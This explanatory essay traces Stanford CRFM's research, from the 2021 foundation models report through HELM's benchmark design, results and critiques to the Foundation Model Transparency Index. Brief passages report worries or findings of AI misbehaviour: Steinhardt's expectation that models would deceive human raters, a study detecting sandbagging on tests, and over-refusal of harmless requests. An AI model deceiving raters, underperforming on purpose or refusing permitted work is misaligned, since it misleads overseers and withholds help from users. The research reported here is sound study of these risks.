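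They did not think this would work in every case. A foundation model can pick up spurious correlations from its training data, and it can't know about events after its training. CLIP did badly on satellite images, and pretraining on ImageNet hardly helped large models with medical scans. Fine-tuning can also distort what a model has already learned, so in some experiments, freezing the model and training only a new last layer gave better results on shifted data than fine-tuning the whole network.

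The section on AI safety and alignment is about four pages long. Its authors define the field by large-scale risks from advanced systems, including global catastrophes. They call these risks more speculative than misuse or ordinary robustness failures, but far larger. Safety researchers had mostly studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, and had worried that it would find a harmful way to do so. The authors argue that a foundation model, which only learns to predict its data, might still come to pursue goals because the data is full of people pursuing theirs. For example, a robot that learned by imitating videos of humans might try to punch its operator if the videos included boxing.

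They also stress how hard it is to know what a model can do. GPT-3 got much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers, so a model may fail a test only because of how the question was written. This makes it risky to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes at least two ways in which future foundation models could contribute to a catastrophe. One is a robustness failure in a weapon, a power grid or a system on which much of the economy depends. Homogenization makes this worse, since a single model used in several critical systems, or in a system and its backup, could fail in all of them at once. The other is misspecified goals. An institution might use powerful models to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit or GDP, and cause environmental or geopolitical harm.

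Michael Xie, Ananya Kumar, Rohan Taori, Tony Lee, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and Tatsunori Hashimoto wrote the section on distribution shift. All seven had co-written papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support, as had six of the report's other authors, including Liang. Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx, who wrote the safety section, had not worked on those papers. Open Philanthropy had funded robustness research as a form of AI safety, but the people it had funded did not write the report's safety section. The clearest link between the two sections is the idea of failures across many systems.

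The people thanked in the acknowledgements include Jacob Steinhardt, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Ludwig Schmidt, who had worked on *Accuracy on the Line*. The acknowledgements do not mention Open Philanthropy. The July 2022 version lists Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation as funders of the centre, and states that their funding was not directly related to the report.

Steinhardt (2021) thought his former colleagues had found the right themes but had not worked out the consequences. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, he argued that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for instance, appeared over a 30-fold increase in size. The ability to hack might appear just as suddenly, before anyone had time to prepare. He also expected deception, because developers increasingly trained models on human ratings,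 and a model can earn a good rating by misleading the rater. Homogenization would slow the response, because so much would already depend on the existing models. He estimated that new abilities took between six months and five years to become common, while institutions often needed years or decades to react.

### What the November 2021 renewal paid for

Three months after the report, Open Philanthropy renewed Liang's funding with $1.5 million for research on "AI safety and alignment". Its staff could already have read the report, so they presumably knew that Liang was now directing a centre for foundation models. The group built its best-known evaluations during the grant's three-year term.

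Nobody has publicly established which projects the money supported. Open Philanthropy named none, and the acknowledgements in the group's earlier papers mention only an "Open Philanthropy Project Award". If later papers use the same wording, an acknowledgement from 2022 could refer to money left over from the first grant. The best indirect evidence is the change in Liang's research focus. Stanford University's page *Percy Liang* lists open-source foundation models and benchmarking as his current focus and robustness among his past topics.

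### Did the name claim too much?

The centre invited debate at a workshop in August 2021 and published several critics' essays on its website. One came from Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley who had called the models "castles in the air" at the workshop. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) questioned the suggestion that these models could be the basis for AI research in general. He had no objection to the technique, and his own group had helped to pioneer pretraining for object recognition in 2014. He believed that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that models that learned only from text had no such grounding. He also thought that researchers habitually invest too much in the current paradigm. In his view, it made sense for Google or Microsoft to bet on language models, but universities should try many other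 ideas.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were harsher. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) contrasted the models with operating systems, which store and retrieve files with the near-perfect reliability that programmers need to write a word processor. GPT-3 was far less reliable. When they described someone with a cold adding a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. They also complained that the report neglected decades of work in linguistics, psychology and other kinds of machine learning, and relied on "magical thinking" about how the problems would be solved.

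Bommasani and Liang replied that they had deliberately chosen "foundation" over "foundational" to describe the models' role in the applications built on them, not to claim that the models were the basis of AI. On grounding, they cited CLIP and MERLOT, a model trained on YouTube videos, as evidence that foundation models need not learn from text alone. They added that a foundation model's fast but superficial judgements could be combined with slower, more logical methods.

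Despite the tone of the debate, both sides thought the models of 2021 were unreliable, and Liang himself called them "shaky foundations". They disagreed about whether the word "foundation" only describes a model's role or also implies that the model performs it well. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use a database, but models now routinely do arithmetic and use databases. Malik's objection to learning from text alone is also weaker now that leading models train on images, sound and video as well.

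### Who benefits, and who can keep up

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw the name "foundation model" as a way to escape criticism. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Whittaker told Tech Brew (*At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, 2021) that someone who searched for the new term would find none of that history. Bommasani and Liang acknowledged the risk but thought the answer was to keep the history in view. They also argued that the name made the old criticisms more serious, because flaws matter more in something that much else depends on. "Large language model" remained the everyday term, so the erasure Whittaker feared did not happen.

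Whittaker's larger worry was the power of technology companies. In a 2021 article quoted in barnoldlaw's *AI Infrastructure* (2025), Whittaker argued that the decade's advances had come mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few of these companies, so relying on such AI would give them influence over both society and the direction of research. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, compared the danger to doctors endorsing cigarettes in the 1950s. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether the answer could simply be "don't".

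The Stanford report deals with some of this. In a passage on when not to build a model, Bommasani and colleagues reject the excuse that someone else would build a worse one. They also warn that companies will neglect unprofitable uses, much as drug companies neglect malaria. But the centre accepted money from Google and Microsoft and planned to improve the models, so it could not offer the kind of independence Whittaker wanted.

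It was also unclear whether a university could do much. GPT-3 reportedly cost $12 million to train, and companies had built nearly all foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that small models were a poor substitute for large ones, because some abilities appear only at large scale. They suggested a publicly funded computing facility, similar to the Hubble telescope, and volunteer computing that would pool spare machines around the world. They expected the gap between private and open models to stay wide or grow.

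Bommasani gave a more practical answer in the podcast. He said that most questions about language models don't require training a large one, and that "there's one BERT paper" but a great many papers about how BERT behaves. Studying models that others had trained was reasonable for a group that had needed months to reproduce GPT-2, but it left academics dependent on the companies for access. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in 2021 that OpenAI offered GPT-3 only to a limited number of people through its own service.

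### The term in law and policy

Governments adopted the term within two years. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting rules for "dual-use foundation models". Its definition begins much like Stanford's, with training on broad data and the general use of self-supervision, then adds conditions on size and the ability to do serious harm. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models, also used the term in its 2024 draft guidelines on misuse. According to Stanford HAI, Bommasani, Liang and three colleagues sent comments on the draft.

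The European Parliament used "foundation model" in its 2023 draft of the AI Act, but the final law refers to "general-purpose AI models", a term nearly identical to one the Stanford group had rejected. The newer term suits a regulator, who needs to know what a model can do more than whether someone has finished adapting it.

### Testing the worry about homogenization

Nobody can safely make several critical systems fail at once, so researchers have tested a milder version of the concern, which is whether shared components cause the same people to lose out everywhere. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently.

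Suppose three employers each reject 20 per cent of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of applicants would be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 2.4 per cent, the measure is 2.4 / 0.8 = 3. If all three use the same program on the same applications, they reject the same 20 per cent, and the measure is 20 / 0.8 = 25. A score of 1 means that sharing has had no visible effect. Dividing by the expected rate keeps the score from rising just because the systems are inaccurate.

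The 2022 team, which included Liang and Ananya Kumar, tested shared training data on three datasets used in fairness research and found that sharing data reliably made outcomes more alike. The results for shared foundation models were mixed, which surprised the researchers. In experiments with CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, building several systems on one model did not always make outcomes more alike. Training only a new last layer gave more uniform failures than fine-tuning the whole network. The 2021 section on distribution shift had recommended looking into last-layer training, so a developer may have to choose between better accuracy on unfamiliar data and failures that are less concentrated on the same people.

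*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test that used real decisions, covering 4.2 million job applications that 156 employers had screened with software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models decided from their play whether to recommend them. Because 42 models screened applicants at more than one company, a rejection at one company meant rejection at any other that used the same model. The models turned down 41.8 per cent of applications on average. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation. If each position had independently turned down the average share, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent, though the true baseline depends on how strict each applicant's chosen positions were. In an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications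 to 108 large companies, the results closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

The team then ran every applicant through every model, which is possible with software but not with human recruiters. Each person would have been recommended for at least one job, but applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Overall, the software recommended people of different races at rates that would not prompt scrutiny under American employment guidelines. As with worst-group accuracy, the disparities appeared only when the results were broken down. In 10.6 per cent of positions there was adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning that the software recommended them at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group and the gap was statistically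 significant.

These models were small classifiers built on shared games, so the study is better evidence about relying on one vendor than about foundation models. Its results may still apply to foundation models, since employers who screen applicants with the same language model would share even more than games.

Not everyone accepts that this is a harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs does not depend on how employers choose. If two firms each have one vacancy and there are three candidates, one candidate will be left without a job whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones. When nothing is known about the rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person in either case. A shared algorithm might even make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one system to inspect.

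This is a strong reply to the claim that shared algorithms leave more people jobless. It is less relevant to the pymetrics findings, which concern who gets considered by a human recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan think that being considered is usually worth little unless it leads to a job. They do accept that employers who all use the same algorithm will tend to choose less well, because several different algorithms of similar quality together draw on more information than any one does. An employer could combine the algorithms into a single better system, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

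## HELM: evaluating language models on many measures at once

Bommasani had argued that academics could learn a great deal from models that other people had trained. The centre's largest project of that kind was HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. The centre released the first version on 17 November 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022). The team ran the same tests on 30 models from 12 organisations and scored the answers for accuracy and six other qualities.

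### Why models were hard to compare

Before HELM, each developer chose its own tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, whose original papers had no datasets in common. The paper compares the 405 datasets that researchers had used on more than 40 language models with HELM's 16 core tests. On average, a model had results on 17.9 per cent of the 16, even counting tests that other people had run later. Several of the 16 had never been used on any of the models. A few models, including ones that Cohere and AI21 Labs sold access to, had no public results at all.

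Even when models took the same test, their scores were not always comparable. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Some teams had fine-tuned their model on the task before testing it, while others had only described the task in a prompt, so their scores measured different things.

The HELM team raised average coverage from 17.9 to 96.0 per cent and tested every model under the same conditions. The remaining 4 per cent is missing because of technical faults in particular models.

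### Choosing what to test

HELM tests language models on scenarios, each a use defined by its task, domain and language. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it and when. Detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt would be one scenario, and answering English questions about doctors' clinical notes would be another.

Earlier test collections mostly gathered datasets that already existed. Liang and colleagues first listed what they might want to test and then chose from the list. For tasks, they started with the subject tracks of a leading conference on language research and kept those that ordinary users would encounter directly, which gave them six tasks and 16 core scenarios, all in English. Nine scenarios involve answering questions, two searching for relevant passages and two summarising news. The other three involve judging whether a film review is positive, spotting toxic comments,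 and doing various practical sorting jobs, such as routing bank customers' queries.

Because they started from a list of what to evaluate, Liang and colleagues could identify whole areas with no usable data, such as text written by elderly people. They also acknowledged that they had tried to cover a good range of tasks and a good range of domains, but not every combination of the two. A model could therefore have a serious weakness in one combination, such as judging comments written by members of a marginalised group, that never appears in its scores.

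They chose the seven measures in a similar way, by collecting the qualities that AI conferences ask researchers to study and dropping those that an outsider can't measure from a model's answers alone. They dropped privacy because it depends on how the developer trained the model, and interpretability because it requires looking inside the model.

| Measure | What the HELM team computed |
|---|---|
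| Accuracy | The usual score for the task, averaged over the test questions |
| Calibration | The gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy on the worst of several versions of each question, with typos or changed capital letters |
| Fairness | The same, with changes of dialect or of the race or gender of the people mentioned, plus accuracy by group where the data allows |
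| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions different groups, or links them with particular jobs |
| Toxicity | The share of answers that Perspective API, an automatic detector, flags as toxic |
| Efficiency | Energy and carbon used in training, and the time taken to answer |

The bias score can be calculated by hand. If a model's answers contain two female words and five male ones, the shares are 2/7 and 5/7. Each is about 0.21 away from one half, so the score is about 0.21. A model that used female and male words equally often would score zero.

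HELM combines 16 scenarios with seven measures, and the team scored 98 of the 112 possible pairs. Most of the others make no sense. For example, a model that only picks an option from a list writes no text that could be toxic. HELM differed from earlier practice mainly in applying so many measures to the same scenarios, whereas researchers had usually tested accuracy on one dataset and bias or toxicity on another. A company that wants a model to answer customers' questions can use HELM to see how accurate and how toxic the model is on the same questions. A further 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, including reasoning, copying copyrighted books and writing disinformation.

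HELM does not measure either of the two kinds of robustness that the group had studied with Open Philanthropy's money. Finding an adversarial example takes many tries for each question, which was too expensive at this scale. Measuring distribution shift requires knowing what a model was trained on, and most developers did not disclose that. HELM instead tests whether models can handle ordinary flaws in their input, such as typos, so a high robustness score does not show that a model can withstand a deliberate attack. HELM does take its toxic comments from the earlier WILDS collection, and like the earlier research, it uses worst-case scores.

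### How three of the scores work

**Expected calibration error.** Sort the model's answers by confidence and split them into ten groups of equal size. In each group, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, ignoring the sign. The expected calibration error is the average of the ten differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. With ten answers and just two groups, suppose that the model averages 60 per cent confidence in the first group and gets three of five right, so there is no gap. In the second it averages 90 per cent and again gets three of five right, a gap of 0.3. The error is 0.15.

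Ananya Kumar, a co-author of HELM, helped prove in 2019 that grouping answers this way can hide calibration error but never add to it. HELM's figures therefore probably make the models look somewhat better calibrated than they are. HELM also reports each model's accuracy on the tenth of questions where its confidence was highest, which can be useful even when the confidence figures are off.

**Worst-case accuracy.** For each question, the team made several altered versions and counted the model as right only if it got the worst one right:

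worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σ_i min_j a(i, j)

where a(i, j) is 1 if the model is right on version j of question i, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right as written. Typos make it fail 10 of the 80, and removing the capital letters also makes it fail 10, of which four are the same questions. Its accuracy is 70 per cent on either altered set, but its worst-case accuracy is 64 per cent, because 16 questions have at least one version that defeats it.

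HELM uses the **mean win rate** to combine scenarios whose scores are on different scales. For each scenario, it calculates the share of the other models that a model beats, then averages these shares over all the scenarios. The result is the chance that the model beats a randomly chosen other model on a randomly chosen scenario. This measure can mislead, as this invented example shows.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Win rate with only A and B | Win rate with all four |
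|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 71 | 40 | 64 | 67% | 67% |
| B | 79 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 33% | 78% |
| C | 60 | 50 | 60 | 57 | | 44% |
| D | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 | | 11% |

When only A and B are compared, A has a much higher win rate, because it beats B twice by a single point and the 50-point defeat counts as one loss. If two weaker models are added, B overtakes A, even though neither model's answers have changed. A model's win rate therefore depends partly on which other models are included, which is awkward for a leaderboard that keeps adding them. A plain average avoids this problem, but it needs scores on a common scale and gives the most influence to the tests with the widest spread of scores. The group's later Arabic leaderboard ranks models by their mean score.

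### One prompt for every model

The team gave every model the same kind of prompt, usually a short instruction, five worked examples and then the question. Every test question in a scenario came with the same examples. The team ran everything three times with different examples, to see how much the choice affected the results, and used at most 1,000 questions per scenario.

Liang and colleagues gave all 30 models the same prompts because they thought people type ordinary requests and a good model should handle them without special phrasing. They knew that tailoring the prompts might raise scores, but it would have rewarded whichever model the testers understood best. Identical prompts still don't suit every model equally. T0++ was built to work without examples, and T5 was never designed to follow instructions in a prompt.

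HELM scores could depend heavily on how a multiple-choice question was presented. A tester can show the model each option separately and see which one the model assigns the highest probability, or list all the options together and ask for a letter. Meta's OPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1 per cent on HellaSwag with the first method and 30.2 per cent with the second, when guessing would get about 25. The better method differed from model to model, so no choice of prompt was neutral, and a HELM score describes a model under one particular set of conditions.

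Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested models without worked examples and compared their rankings with HELM's on 14 tests that both had used. The rankings agreed well on ten tests, with an average correlation of 0.74. The average was only 0.25 on the other four, where the model had to write an answer that matched a label exactly. But the two projects shared just three models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so either average could easily have been different. The comparison fits the 2022 findings on prompts but adds little to them.

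### What the 2022 study found

The full study consisted of 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The runs required 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for open models. The models are long obsolete, so the scores now matter mainly as a record of the field shortly before ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, and the most robust and fairest by HELM's measures. Anthropic's model ranked in the top three on all three measures with 52 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as its closest rival on accuracy, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The OpenAI and Anthropic models had both been instruction-tuned, meaning they were given additional training to follow requests, and Liang and colleagues thought this explained much of their success. Size still helped, as every model that won more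 than 55 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy had at least 50 billion parameters.

Ten of the models were open for anyone to download, 17 were available only through companies' own services, and three were closed to the public. The best open models trailed the best of the others on every core scenario, and in six of the nine question-answering scenarios no open model made the top three. Liang and colleagues treated these results as a snapshot, since recent open releases had already narrowed the gap a good deal and some strong closed models, such as Google's PaLM, were not available for testing.

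Small changes to the wording of a test could sharply reduce a model's accuracy. TNLG v2, the Microsoft and Nvidia model, ranked third on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, with a score of 72.6 per cent. When the questions were slightly reworded, its score fell to 38.9 per cent. OPT's accuracy at detecting toxic comments was 50.1 per cent, close to guessing. Its scores were almost the same on comments that mentioned Black people (51.3 per cent) and White people (50.8 per cent), but the same kind of changes lowered them to 8.8 and 24.3 per cent respectively.

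Performance also varied by dialect. OPT was the best of the 30 models at predicting the next words of tweets, but it did about 40 per cent worse on tweets in African American English than on those in White English, averaging 2.114 bits per byte of text against 1.506 (lower is better).

Across most scenarios, however, the more accurate models were also more robust and fairer. The robustness result resembles the straight-line relationships that Miller and colleagues had found under distribution shift. The fairness result surprised the team because several earlier studies had found a trade-off with accuracy. Liang and colleagues thought the pattern depended partly on how they had defined the measures. That seems right, because HELM's robustness and fairness scores both measure accuracy on slightly altered questions, so they could not vary much independently of accuracy. Accuracy, robustness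 and fairness, three of HELM's seven measures, therefore provide mostly overlapping evidence.

The link between accuracy and calibration varied by task. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a test of basic science. The best model overall, text-davinci-002, scored 40.8 per cent at picking out papers for a review of charitable giving, while several weaker models reached 97.5 per cent.

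Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, so the model can get them right from memory. The HELM team could inspect the training data of only a few models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, and otherwise relied on what developers disclosed. They flagged the cases they knew of and said they did not know how far contamination affected the rest. The problem hasn't become easier to solve, because developers now publish less about their data and HELM's questions have been on the open web for years. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists contamination among the recurring faults of AI benchmarks, along with developers gaming the results. HELM publishes every prompt and answer, which lets outsiders check its work but also makes the questions easier to collect for training.

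### Who paid for it

Good Ventures dates Open Philanthropy's grant for HELM to April 2023, five months after the first release, so that grant did not fund the first version. The grant paid for one more engineer on the project, whose paper already had 50 authors.

Other Open Philanthropy grants were more closely connected to HELM. Liang's second research grant had been running for a year when HELM came out. Open Philanthropy describes the 2023 award as following that support, though it doesn't say that the earlier money went to HELM. Dimitris Tsipras, whom the paper lists as a major contributor, and Shibani Santurkar, another author, both held Open Philanthropy awards for work on adversarial robustness. HELM left out that kind of robustness, so the awards supported two of the people who built it more than the subject of the work.

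OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, whose models were being tested, gave the team enough free credit to cover the commercial fees, so it did not have to pay the $38,001 itself. The owners of the closed models gave access and paid their own costs. The team ran the open models on machines that the company Together had linked across several institutions. This help made a very large study affordable for a university, but a developer that didn't want to take part could refuse access.

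### From one grid to many leaderboards

The 2022 grid was expensive to run and hard to read, and the centre soon began to split it into several leaderboards. The first, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), was inspired by the simplicity of a popular leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *HELM Lite* covered 31 models, including closed ones that the Hugging Face leaderboard left out.

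| Leaderboard | First release | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | General ability, including maths, law, medicine and translation |
| AIR-Bench | 2024 | Whether a model refuses 5,694 harmful requests, in 314 categories of risk drawn from government rules and company policies |
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | Five existing tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception |
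| MedHELM | 2025 | Medical work, based on a list of 121 tasks that clinicians helped to draw up |
| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | General knowledge, graduate-level science, following instructions, everyday requests and competition maths |
| HELM Long Context | September 2025 | Five tasks with inputs hundreds of thousands of tokens (word-pieces) long |
| HELM Arabic | December 2025 | Seven sets of questions in Arabic |

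The same software also runs tests of models that handle images and sound, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Researchers elsewhere use it too. Desai and colleagues, who counted 142 models and 51 benchmarks in HELM, used it as one of two starting points for their own collection of tests.

The separate leaderboards were easier to use, but a reader who wants to know both how able and how safe a model is must now look at two leaderboards with different questions. This is close to the arrangement that HELM was supposed to replace. In 2022 Liang and colleagues had objected to measuring accuracy in one place and harms in another, because it hid the trade-offs and made everything except accuracy look secondary.

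Some of the later work had commercial partners. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes a collaboration with the luxury-goods group LVMH, with money from Stanford's programme for industrial affiliates. Arabic.AI was the partner for the Arabic leaderboard, and its own model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. Stanford CRFM disclosed the partnership and published all the answers, so anyone can check the scoring. But the results also depended on the team's decision to turn off "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it replies, and to leave out models that can't turn it off. This made the comparison consistent, but it excluded some strong competitors and tested others below their best.

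The centre has since stopped developing HELM. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software as time allows since 1 June 2026. The leaderboards take no new results, so anyone choosing between current models in December 2026 will have to look elsewhere or run the tests themselves. The old results remain online and the software still works, though tests may fail as companies change their services or withdraw models. Users can still submit code for notable new models and tests. The medical work has continued separately. In October 2026 Stanford HAI published an account of three years of building harder and more realistic medical tests, by Nigam Shah, who helped create MedHELM, and Jonathan Chen.

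Many of HELM's questions had become too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, links saturation to a benchmark's age and scale, and reports that keeping the test questions private helps little.

In 2022 the best model solved 52.1 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and only one other got above 16. Leading models now solve nearly all of them. From the start, the automatic scores for summarisation could not distinguish models whose summaries differed visibly in quality. HELM Capabilities moved to harder tests, but by the end of 2025 leading models had passed 90 per cent on the hardest version of one of these, the science test GPQA. Mai and Attia chose their long-context tests partly because models did not yet score near the maximum on many of them.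 Each HELM test consists of a prompt and a written answer, so HELM can't measure what an agent does over many steps, which Open Philanthropy paid the group to test from 2024.

### Do the scores measure what their names suggest?

Harder questions can fix saturation, but a deeper objection is that a test called "bias" or "reasoning" may measure something else. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues from Michigan, Stanford and several other institutions examined this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and applying two checks from psychology. Tests of the same trait should rank models in roughly the same order, and tests of different traits should agree less. Where they could, they grouped the tests by HELM's own categories.

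The clearest failure was BBQ, which HELM used in 2022 and again in HELM Safety. One of its questions mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names the man may be biased, or it may just fail to notice that the question can't be answered. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. When companies release a model, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result they report.

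The HELM team had seen a sign of this four years earlier. On BBQ, text-davinci-002 was the most accurate by far, at 89.5 per cent, and only two other models got above 40. Those three were the only models whose errors on the unanswerable questions followed common social prejudices. A buyer who used BBQ accuracy to measure fairness would have picked the models that showed these prejudices. BBQ has a separate bias score that avoids this mistake, but companies report it less often than accuracy.

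The second finding is that knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as they agreed with each other. This suggests that HELM's separate scores for knowledge and reasoning may not be much more informative than a single score. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because separate skills can improve together, as children's reading and arithmetic do with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could raise every score at once.

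Safety tests had the opposite problem. Tests with the same name, such as "refusal" or "bias", often gave conflicting results, and some correlations were below zero. Desai and colleagues do not call the tests badly made. Part of the reason may be that "bias" covers several different things, so two sound tests could rank models differently. Still, leaderboards rank models by their average over a group of safety tests, and that average may not correspond to any single property. The exception was that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise one score while lowering the other.

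Desai and colleagues tried to predict how closely two benchmarks would agree, and found that a shared format (multiple choice, exact written answers, or answers marked by another language model) had about twice the effect of a shared subject. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the marking, a shared subject no longer had a positive effect. HELM Safety uses language models to mark most of its tests, so some of the apparent agreement about safety could reflect which answers the marking model scores highly.

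Others have reached similar conclusions. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in how they connect a score to the quality it is meant to measure. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use GPQA to show that people can draw unjustified conclusions from a careful test. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer science questions, but companies have presented it as evidence of reasoning in general. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

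These criticisms apply to nearly all benchmarks, and HELM holds up better than most. The Stanford group listed what it had left out, warned about contamination and prompts, and published the individual answers, which makes studies like Desai's much easier to do. HELM's weak point is how it turns those answers into a single rank, because most readers remember the rank.

Recent work suggests that fewer questions could give the same information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, estimating how difficult and how informative each question is. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough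 to recover a model's score, at 1 to 3 per cent of the usual cost. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, also used the method to catch simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. HELM's scores rest on the assumption that a model answers a test question as it would answer a user, which was reasonable for the models of 2022 but is much less safe now.

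## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

HELM's tests show how a model answers questions, and its team published every answer to make language models more transparent. But the answers don't show what data a developer trained the model on, who labelled that data or how many people use the model, and usually only the developer knows. In October 2023 CRFM, working with researchers at MIT and Princeton, began to score companies on how much of this information they disclose.

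In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, including Liang, justified the project by comparing AI with social media. Social media companies' secrecy about how they moderated posts and shared users' data had contributed to serious harm. The team hoped public scores would push AI companies to be more open. It has published three editions, and no 2026 edition is known.

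### From a question to a score

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, which the team calls indicators. Each is worth one point, and a company's score is its total. The questions fall into three groups, ordered from what goes into building a model to how it is used.

| Group | Questions in 2023 | Questions in 2025 | Examples from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (what goes into the model) | 32 | 34 | Data sources, pay of data workers, energy used, total cost |
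| Model | 33 | 30 | Architecture, risk tests, the level of risk that would stop a release |
| Downstream (how people use it) | 35 | 36 | Amount of use, bans on certain uses, reporting of security incidents |

One point in the 2025 index depends on whether the developer discloses the type and amount of the main hardware it used to build the model. In 2024 Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which gives both. For its 2025 model, Llama 4, Meta reported 7.38 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. It got no point because that total gives the type of chip but not the number: 16,000 chips would reach it in about 19 days, and 1,000 chips in about ten months. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, kept its point by reporting that it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 per cent from Nvidia and 40 per cent from Google.

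Two researchers score each question separately, then discuss any disagreements. Their initial scores matched 85 per cent of the time in 2023 and 89 per cent in 2025.

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whatever the researchers think of the practice. In 2023, a company that did not do something, such as collect feedback from users, could generally earn the point by saying so. Since 2025, a company can also earn a point by explaining that another party holds the information and naming that party. This may be how Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned every point for usage data in 2025, when no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

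### How the team gathered evidence

In 2023 the team searched for public information about each company's main model, using a cut-off date of 15 September. It then sent the scores to the companies and gave them two weeks to object. All ten replied, and eight contested particular scores, almost nine each on average. They gained an average of 1.25 points.

The team changed its method for the second edition, in May 2024, and asked 19 developers to write reports answering all 100 questions. Fourteen did so, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). A company could now earn a point for information it first published in its report. On average, the companies released new information on 16.6 questions.

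For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 developers, but only seven agreed to write reports. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team itself wrote reports for six others it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

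For those six companies, an AI agent searched alongside the researchers. For the average company, it found additional information on 13 questions and missed something the researchers had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers checked its findings and decided all the scores themselves. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, and the team was scoring Anthropic on its disclosures about that same model.

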